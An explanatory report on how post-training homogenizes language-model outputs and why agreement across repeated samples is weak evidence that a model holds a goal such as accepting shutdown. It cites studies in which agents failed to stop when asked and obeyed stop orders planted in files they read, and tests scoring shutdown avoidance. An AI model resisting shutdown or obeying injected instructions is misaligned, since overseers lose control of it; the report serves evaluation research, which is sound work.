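# Output homogenization after post-training and what agreement across repeated samples shows about a model's goals

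## Repeated sampling, post-training and the problem they create together

Output homogenization, also called mode collapse or diversity collapse, is the fall in variety among a language model's answers to one prompt after the training that turns the model into an assistant. It makes the model less useful to people who want varied stories or many different attempts at a hard problem. It also affects safety testing, where evaluators often use repeated-sampling checks. They ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of a stable tendency, for example that the model would let its operators switch it off. If training makes a model's answers more alike in general, this agreement may be weak evidence of that tendency.

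### From scores to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again. Drawing a sample means letting the decoder pick each token at random, according to the probabilities, until the answer is complete.

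For a token $i$ with score $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can normally choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy case. A customer-service agent has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

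| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, ten independent draws would all come out as "look up the order" only about 1% of the time (0.64 to the tenth power), compared with about 25% of the time at temperature 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore makes unanimous agreement more than twenty times as likely, even though the model and its scores stay the same.

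The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model, a prompt and a decoder setting therefore define a probability distribution over whole answers. Most of those answers differ only in wording, so an evaluator sorts them into answer classes, such as "accepts shutdown" and "resists shutdown". The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. The agreement rate is the share of samples that fall into the most common class.

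The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences came from server load, which changes how many requests the server processes in one batch. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and the rounding errors depend on that order. A tiny difference in scores is enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. After the company's engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

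Queens is in New York City, so where the texts first diverged, both versions gave the same answer about where Feynman was born. Variety in wording is poor evidence that a model would ever give a different answer, and a count of distinct texts mostly measures noise.

Outside evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 that sets a non-default temperature returns an error. They therefore have to sample those two models at the default, and cannot measure how much the agreement between samples depends on temperature. When a model runs as an agent, with tools and memory, its outputs can also vary for reasons unrelated to the decoder. Hydari and Iqbal's examples include live databases, changed web pages and retrieved documents.

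### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its distribution over continuations roughly follows that of human writing. When prompted with a question about being shut down, it may produce a calm reply, a scene from a science-fiction script, or four more questions in the same style.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The open model family Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers released the model at each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how its answers changed across these stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers went through three post-training stages.

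Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability it gives them. Olmo 3's training set for this stage held about 2.3 million worked answers, written by just two other AI models.

The next stage, preference fine-tuning, uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements as a score, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to favour answers the judges would pick. Olmo 3 went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs.

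The last stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Olmo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts for this stage.

In their standard form, none of these stages rewards a model for giving different answers to the same question. Often users don't want different answers. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the best answer every time. But the narrowing also affects questions with no single best answer. Karouzos and colleagues found it on prompts about contested values as well as on mathematics, by amounts that depend on the task and on how one measures variety.

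### Why evaluators sample more than once

One reason to sample a model repeatedly is to find out whether a factual answer is reliable. If a model gives five different answers to a sum, at least four are wrong. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times at a temperature of 0.2. On mathematics, the answers were consistent and correct. On a task of predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, more than half of the questions drew inconsistent answers, and the models repeated themselves far more often than they were right. Agreement was therefore a good guide to accuracy in mathematics but a bad one in emoji prediction. The researchers could discover this because both tasks had answer keys.

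Another reason to sample repeatedly is to estimate how often a behavior occurs. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests of whether seven models would stop when asked. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and presented the result to the models. The rate of non-compliance can be measured without a theory of why a model fails to stop, but it must be reported with the test conditions because it depends on them. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of the tests built on one set of software tasks and in 11.7% of those built on another.

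Evaluators also sample repeatedly to infer a disposition or a goal, which is the most ambitious use of the method. They have no answer key to check such an inference against. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and took the pattern of answers as evidence that models have values, which they define as a "latent and stable preference structure".

The focus here is on inferring a model's dispositions and goals, because output homogenization harms that most. Suppose a model has learned to give one fixed reply to a certain prompt. An evaluator measuring how often it gives that reply will get the right figure, close to 100%, and an evaluator checking facts can compare the reply with the truth. But an evaluator who wants to know what the model would do elsewhere, and why, learns very little from the fixed reply, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence.

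### Ten answers about shutdown

Suppose a company's coding agent is halfway through moving a customer database to a new server. An evaluator opens ten separate conversations, each containing the same record of the half-finished job, and asks in each whether the model would accept if its operator told it to shut down now. The model answers yes every time. Some answers also offer handover notes, but all ten belong in the class "accepts shutdown", so the agreement rate is 100%.

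The evaluator wants to report a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. Ten draws from one prompt cover only one situation. They don't show what the model would do if the job were one step from completion, if the order came from an automated monitor, or if the model had to run the shutdown command itself instead of talking about it. A disposition can also be shallow, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the latest message proposes. That habit would produce ten yeses here, and ten more if the next message proposed ignoring the operator.

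A coherent goal is an aim that explains a model's choices across different situations and changes them when the relevant facts change. If a model accepts shutdown because it aims to leave its operators in control, its answer should change when the person giving the order has no authority over it. It should also decline to help a colleague disable the off switch. If the model has only memorized a reply to questions about shutdown, we have no reason to expect either behavior.

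A model can lean steadily one way on a given question without any single aim behind its choices as a whole. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, with four wordings of each question and both orders of presentation. If the choices came from one ranking plus random noise, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as reliably. When GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and then, strongly, the old woman over the athlete. Across nearly all combinations of model and task, they could reject a single noisy ranking, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. They make no claim about the models' internal mechanisms.

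For shutdown, the disposition that evaluators care about is corrigibility: accepting correction, modification and shutdown by those authorized to order them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the original definition, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
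- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The ten answers bear only on the first item, and only as a statement of what the model would do. They also don't show whether the model would stop only for someone with the authority to stop it. Biyani and colleagues hid stop orders inside files and query results that agents read during their work, where an agent ought to ignore them, and gave the agents no way to check where an order came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A model that obeys any stop order it reads could give ten perfect answers about the database job, and a stranger could still stop it by planting an order in text it reads.

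Some prompts make the problem worse by asking directly for the reassuring answer. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), one test prompt tells the model to "state for the record that you accept being switched off". A model that merely follows instructions would write the same sentence as a model disposed to accept shutdown. The prompt's grading rules sensibly require graders to disregard tone and look at what the model tries to do about the shutdown, such as plead, stall or ask for a backup copy. Good grading classifies the answer correctly but cannot show why the model gave it.

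So there are two explanations for the ten yeses. The model may have something like a commitment, which would lead it to accept shutdown in many other situations as well. Or post-training may have left it with one stock reply, a polite acceptance, that it gives to any prompt like this one. Both explanations predict ten yeses out of ten and yeses on the next ninety draws, so asking again does little to separate them. A model that gives the stock reply isn't necessarily hiding any resistance and might shut down without fuss when ordered to, but the evaluator doesn't yet know whether it would.

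Researchers are usually careful not to infer a goal from a model's answer when the answer is alarming. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It counts KEEP as shutdown avoidance within the test, but adds that this does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. By the same standard, choosing STOP should not be taken to establish that the model is content to be switched off.

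The closest evidence that a model can answer consistently without behaving consistently comes from research on personality. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave standard psychological questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained counterparts, collecting 27 answers to each item across varied system prompts, temperatures and repeat runs. The post-trained models described themselves far more consistently, with variability 40% lower on the Big Five personality traits and 45% lower on self-regulation. The researchers then gave twelve post-trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and deference to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a self-described trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans predicts, where chance would give 50%.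 This comparison with humans is a weakness, since a model's stable dispositions could relate to its self-descriptions differently from the way a person's do, and the largest Qwen model did match the human pattern 82% of the time. None of the tasks involved shutdown. But for most of these models, post-training made self-descriptions more consistent without making them a usable guide to behavior.

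## How much evidence agreement carries

An observation counts in favor of a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes it more probable than the rival hypothesis does. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. Write $G$ for "the model has a coherent goal of accepting shutdown", $N$ for "it has no such goal", and $E$ for the answers the evaluator saw. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

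The prior odds are the evaluator's odds before sampling. The likelihood ratio multiplies them, so a ratio of 10 makes them ten times larger and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the observation looks striking.

A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons, who died in 1996 and 1998, each within weeks of birth. The conviction was later overturned on appeal. A paediatrician had told the trial court that two natural deaths in such a family had a probability of 1 in 73 million. He got this by multiplying 1 in 8,543, the figure for one death, by itself, which is valid only if the deaths were independent, and shared genes or surroundings could have linked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) adds that both babies would have died under either hypothesis, murder or natural causes, so the likelihood ratio of the two deaths is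 1. The comparison therefore depended on how probable each explanation was beforehand.

### Ten yeses out of ten

The example here is the coding agent that accepted shutdown in all ten conversations. The rates below are illustrative and weren't measured on any model.

- A model with the goal says yes with probability 0.95 per sample.
- A model without the goal says yes with probability 0.6 if its answers are still varied.
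- A model without the goal says yes with probability 0.97 if post-training has homogenized its answers onto yes, for instance because judges preferred polite acceptance.

Let $h$ be the share of goal-less models that post-training has homogenized onto yes. If the samples are independent, the likelihood ratio for ten yeses is

$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{h \times 0.97^{10} + (1-h) \times 0.6^{10}} = \frac{0.599}{0.737\,h + 0.00605\,(1-h)}$$

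The table gives the result for several values of $h$, starting from a 30% prior that the model has the goal. It also covers the reverse case, in which only six of ten answers are yes.

| Share of goal-less models homogenized onto yes | Ten yeses: odds for the goal | Probability of the goal afterwards | Six yeses: odds against the goal | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 to 1 | 98% | 260 to 1 | 0.2% |
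| 1% | 45 to 1 | 95% | 257 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.6 to 1 | 76% | 234 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 2 to 1 | 46% | 156 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.01 to 1 | 30% | 52 to 1 | 0.8% |

If no goal-less models are homogenized, ten yeses in a row are nearly conclusive evidence that a model has the goal. If 40% of them are homogenized, the odds that the model has the goal are still slightly below even after ten yeses, and at 80% the check is practically useless. Even 1% is enough to halve the weight of the evidence. A homogenized model is about 122 times as likely as a varied one to say yes ten times in a row, so homogenized models can produce a large share of the unanimous results even when they are rare.

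The same effect appears outside AI. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modeled a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are badly run, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses, never reaches 95%, and then declines, because a longer run of agreement is stronger evidence of a bad line-up. Ten samples from one model are less independent than ten witnesses, since they are closer to ten interviews with the same person.

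For questions about shutdown, $h$ is largely a guess. The 2025 "Artificial Hivemind" paper, well known for arguing that models converge on the same outputs, reported that 25 models asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time produced two main clusters of answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. Its reproduction collected 50 samples from each of 15 models on 12 topics and found more than two clusters for every topic. This is a reason not to assume that homogenization is total, but metaphors are very different from yes-or-no questions about being switched off.

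Evidence closer to the shutdown case suggests a higher $h$. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models predicted about their own behavior with what they did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure), and a model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models'. The models gave these generic answers even though, in tests of how they act as agents, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. If "yes, I would accept shutdown" is also a generic answer that most assistants give, then models will say it with or without the goal, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

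### Six yeses out of ten

Homogenization weakens the evidence from disagreement much less. The chance of exactly six yeses in ten is about 0.001 for a model with the goal, 0.25 for a varied model without it and 0.0001 for a homogenized one. Since homogenized models almost never give a six–four split, they barely affect the calculation, and the odds against the goal are roughly $260 \times (1-h)$. Going from no homogenization to 40% cuts these odds by 40%, while it cuts the odds for the goal after ten yeses by a factor of about fifty.

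This asymmetry depends on the stock answer being the one the goal predicts. If post-training had pushed goal-less models toward resisting shutdown, ten yeses would be even stronger evidence for the goal than in the table's top row. The asymmetry also requires that a fair number of goal-less models still give varied answers. At $h = 99\%$, a six–four split counts against the goal by less than 3 to 1. Finally, the samples must be independent, which they are not if, for example, a temporary fault in the test setup spoils several at once.

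The most fragile assumption is that a model with the goal almost never answers no to this prompt. Suppose the record of the database job doesn't show who gave the shutdown order. A model that accepts shutdown only from authorized people might reasonably request confirmation, and a grader might count that as a no. If one in ten of the models with the goal answers yes only 60% of the time for reasons like this, six yeses out of ten at $h = 40\%$ count against the goal by about 6 to 1 instead of 156 to 1. The weight of ten yeses barely changes, from 2.0 to 1.8. So an evaluator who gets six yeses should read the four dissenting answers before drawing conclusions from the count.

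### What another ninety samples would add

With $h$ at 40%, the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the model has the goal, a 28% chance that it is goal-less and homogenized, and a 42% chance that it is goal-less and varied. After ten yeses, these probabilities become 46%, 53% and less than 1%. The ten samples all but eliminate the varied model, but the two remaining explanations both predict a yes nearly every time.

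There is a ceiling on what further yeses can do. Let $g$, $s$ and $v$ be the yes-rates of a model with the goal, a homogenized model and a varied one. If $s$ is at least as high as $g$, then for any number $n$ of unanimous yeses

$$\frac{g^n}{h\,s^n + (1-h)\,v^n} \;<\; \frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^n \;\le\; \frac{1}{h}$$

At $h = 40\%$ the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, so an evaluator with a prior of 30% cannot end up above 52%, even with a million samples.

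With the illustrative rates, the ratio peaks at 2.05 after seven yeses and then falls. A hundred yeses in a row would count against the goal by about 3 to 1. This is the line-up effect again, but here it comes entirely from setting the goal's yes-rate at 0.95 and the stock answer's at 0.97. If the goal's rate were 0.99, the same hundred yeses would favor the goal by about 19 to 1. Large samples can separate the two explanations only through small differences in how often each kind of model fails to answer yes. To use those differences, an evaluator would need to know the failure rates in advance to within a percentage point or two, and has no obvious way to find them.

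*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the same difficulty in research on learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the default under prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behavior in every shock experiment, so decades of these experiments could not decide between them. An experiment for which the theories made different predictions settled the question. Researchers silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were successfully ending their shocks. If helplessness is learned, those rats should have coped normally afterwards, but they became passive, as the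 default theory predicted.

Repeated sampling establishes how the model will answer that prompt. A model that said yes only half the time would give ten yeses in ten samples about once in a thousand attempts, so the evaluator can set that possibility aside. If an operator will only ever ask about shutdown in this form, with this kind of record above the question, the yes-rate may be most of what the operator needs to know about the reply. More samples make the estimate of that rate more precise, which is useful when the evaluator wants to know the rate.

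### Should an agent be predictable anyway?

This report has so far treated homogenization as a contaminant that mimics evidence of a goal, but Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a real agent should produce concentrated output. They drew 100 continuations of each of 80 short prompts from base models and from versions trained with RLHF, and set the decoders so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases. The RLHF models still repeated long passages. On average, the most common run of ten words or tokens appeared in 60% of a prompt's continuations. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, one model produced nearly the same passages in the same order almost every time and varied mainly the text between them. Li and colleagues call the shared passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as a blueprint for the answer.

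Li and colleagues explain this through planning, which is useless if the next state of the world is random whatever an agent does. When a model writes a long answer, most of what comes next is its own text, so it cannot steer toward anything unless it can foresee that text. Training that rewards whole answers should therefore push the model toward passages from which it can continue reliably. They conclude that being predictable to oneself is probably inevitable in a successful agent. This predictability involves more than low diversity. When they adjusted an RLHF model's sampling to make it about as diverse as its base model, the RLHF model was still more confident about its own text than the base model was about its own.

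The argument is plausible for a single run. A repeated-sampling check, though, compares separate runs. Imagine a model that flips a fair coin between accepting and resisting shutdown, and then carries through whichever comes up. From its first sentence onward it is perfectly predictable to itself, and it can plan as far ahead as it likes. Its collision probability, the chance that two independent answers fall into the same class, is only one half. In terms of entropy, if the model picks a plan $Z$ at random from $k$ equally likely plans and the answer $Y$ then follows from the plan,

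$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z) = \log k + 0$$

Planning requires the second term to be small. The agreement rate across fresh conversations also depends on the first term, and the planning argument does not require $k$ to be 1. A model that says yes by habit can give answers that agree 97% of the time without having a plan.

Li and colleagues argue that separate runs should converge because training favors passages that have earned high reward before, since straying from them is risky. But this applies to any model trained this way, whether or not it has a goal concerning shutdown. If they are right, more models without such a goal will have homogenized answers, which raises $h$ and makes ten yeses weaker evidence for the goal. Assuming that a model with the goal would be perfectly consistent doesn't help much, since raising its yes-rate from 0.95 to 1 lifts the ratio for ten yeses at $h = 40\%$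 only from 2.0 to 3.3.

Later work also weakens the link between predictability within a run and agency. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually falls as a model writes, making the output more predictable. But it also falls in base models, and even when the prompt is a string of random characters, where there is nothing to plan. When the researchers replaced the opening of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. They attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own growing text. Post-training separately reduces the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. Models therefore become more predictable within a run whether or not they have an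 aim.

### Local habits and wider goals

The objection is right that a model with a reliable stock yes has a disposition of a kind. Schulz and Scheuber use "disposition" for what a machine does when its abilities are intact, and the stock yes fits that use. The model repeats it in every fresh conversation that contains the prompt, because training has built it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. But the evaluator doesn't know how far the disposition extends. It might cover every shutdown order the model will ever get, or only polite questions about shutdown in a chat window.

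Psychologists face a similar problem in telling habits from goal-directed actions. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing. While the food stays attractive, the rat presses either way. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, describes the standard test, outcome devaluation. After training, experimenters make the reward unattractive, for example by pairing the food with a toxin, and then check whether the animal still performs the action when no food is available. If it does, they call the action a habit. In many of these studies the action stayed goal-directed even after extensive training, and Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, note that researchers have found it hard to turn people's goal-directed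 actions into habits by training. Long repetition is therefore poor evidence of either a habit or a goal.

A similar test works on a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. In one set of mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the agent picked up the key in all 100 runs. It might have done so because the key opened the door to the goal, or because it was drawn to keys whatever their use. More runs with the door in place would not have shown which. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent picked it up in only 17% of runs. Most of the key-taking evidently did serve the goal, but some of it looks like a pull toward keys themselves, and 75% of the agent's wasted moves in these mazes went toward the key.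 Rotating or reflecting mazes made no significant difference to the agent's performance, as one would also expect if it was heading for the goal square and not repeating a memorized route.

A model could also make the same choice repeatedly because of the order of a list. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which of six potions to learn to brew, with 50 runs per model, and compared them with 175 people. The people explored and differed from one another, while runs of the same model differed little. Most models either exploited a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly. The study used ten arrangements of the potions and recorded the list position of each run's favorite. If the order had never changed, a model that always picked the first item would have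 looked the same as one that firmly preferred that potion.

For shutdown, the counterpart of spoiling the reward is to keep the question the same but have the order come from someone with no authority over the system. This should change the model's answer if it comes from a goal, but not if it is a stock answer. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when experimenters don't devalue the outcome thoroughly enough, they mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Similarly, a model that has the goal of keeping its operators in control may still say yes because it missed the line that identified the sender. Before treating an unchanged yes as a stock answer, an evaluator can first ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, who gave the order and whether that person had the authority to give it.

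## How post-training produces agreement

The calculations above used a guess for $h$, the share of goal-less models that post-training has homogenized to answer yes. There is reason to expect $h$ to be substantial, because preference fine-tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certain answer on any topic.

### From a slight preference to a near-certain answer

RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, which researchers call the reference model. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the same probability for the trained model, and let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

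$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained distribution has moved from the reference and is zero only if the two are identical. Developers choose $\beta$, the strength of the penalty.

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

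Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. For any two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

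So training adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds the model started with. DPO aims at the same optimum.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B equal the reward gap. If 55% of raters prefer A, the gap is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives answer A if the reference model gives each answer half the time.

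| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If 55% of raters prefer A, the chance that ten samples are all A rises from about one in a thousand for the evenly split reference model to 28% at $\beta=0.1$ and 84% at $\beta=0.05$. The homogenized model in the earlier calculation answered yes with probability 0.97. Reaching that probability from an evenly split reference model would require 59% of raters to prefer yes at $\beta=0.1$, and just under 51% at $\beta=0.01$.

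Real training runs usually stop short of the optimum, and training cannot change a network's answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. The table therefore shows which way training pushes and how strongly, but it does not predict the outputs of any particular model.

No term in the formula stands for a goal. The reference probabilities describe what the starting model tended to write, the rewards describe what raters liked, and $\beta$ is a number the developers picked. Training can change how often the model accepts shutdown even if the raters had no view on shutdown. Suppose the starting model accepts and resists shutdown equally often, half of the accepting answers but only a tenth of the resisting answers are warmly worded, and 60% of raters prefer warm wording regardless of content. At $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the probability of each warmly worded answer relative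 to a plain one by about 58. The model then accepts shutdown 81% of the time, up from 50%.

The formula doesn't rule out a goal either, because it specifies how probable each answer should be but not how the network produces those probabilities.

### What the penalty does and doesn't preserve

Slocum and colleagues prove a compact form of the two-answer result. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. The usual settings of $\beta$ therefore raise the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. They point out that this affects even choices nobody cares about, such as the choice between two synonyms. Raters with no real preference will split almost evenly, but the optimal model will use one of the words nearly all the time. In 1,000 comparisons between equally good words, chance alone can easily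 produce a split of about 51.6% to 48.4%. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would lead to one word being used 99.8% of the time at $\beta=0.01$, but only 65% of the time with the stronger penalty of $\beta=0.1$.

The pressure toward a single answer comes from the reward, and the KL penalty at its usual strength resists it only weakly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward with no penalty leads to a degenerate distribution. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of diversity, which is a slightly odd way to describe the problem. The penalty combines a term that favors variety with one that favors staying close to the reference model, and a single number, $\beta$, weights both. Developers therefore can't encourage more variety without also tying the model more tightly to the reference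 model. Slocum and colleagues weight the two terms separately, and in their experiments this made answers more varied with less damage to quality than raising the temperature.

Developers may also want some of this sharpening. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. When the minority's ratings are mistakes, amplifying the majority's preference corrects them, as a majority vote would. An evaluator can't tell from unanimous output whether training removed random error or overrode a real difference of opinion.

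GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same log-odds formula to work out when the optimum has a single peak. This happens, for example, when the penalty is weak and the rewards are unequal. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, an answer with a reward 0.1 higher than another's becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely, even if the reference model gave both the same probability.

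A single peak can also remain when rewards are equal, as they often are in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, where every correct answer earns 1. The reward terms then cancel, so training removes wrong answers but leaves the ratio of any two correct answers' probabilities as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model wrote one correct solution fifty times as often as another, the optimal model does too.

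When the rewards favor one answer and the reference model favors another, $\beta$ determines which answer the trained model gives more often. Suppose the reference model resists shutdown 80% of the time and 55% of raters prefer acceptance. The optimal model accepts shutdown 33% of the time at $\beta=0.3$, 65% at $\beta=0.1$ and 93% at $\beta=0.05$. The same raters and reference model can therefore produce a model that usually resists shutdown or one that almost always accepts it, depending on the value of $\beta$, which outside evaluators may never learn.

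In a small experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually the 1 it had favored from the start. When they adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced a nearly even mix and still got the format right, which shows that the model could learn the task without collapsing to one number.

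The equal-reward result can't fully explain this collapse. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should be the same as in the starting model, so unless that model almost never wrote 2, the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

### Why common answers become more common

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that maximizing average reward favors the answers a model already gives most often, even when other answers are equally good. A model can earn reward only for answers it produces, so training strengthens common answers more often, which makes them more common still.

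They analyze a simplified learner that chooses among a few outcomes, with one adjustable score per outcome and no KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn 1, and all other answers earn 0. The learner starts with A at 50%, B at 30% and wrong answers at 20%. A and B have the same advantage, but A's is multiplied by a larger probability, so A's lead over B grows. Solving the equation for this case gives the following path.

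| Wrong answers | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% |

By the time the learner has all but stopped making mistakes, it has also nearly stopped giving B, which was never worse than A.

This collapse can be avoided, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the exploration or regularization. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities do not change. A KL penalty changes the objective, and with exact optimization it would return A and B to their starting ratio of 5 to 3. The analysis applies most directly to training without a KL penalty, such as the last stage of Olmo 3. Even there, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of meaning increased slightly in one line of models.

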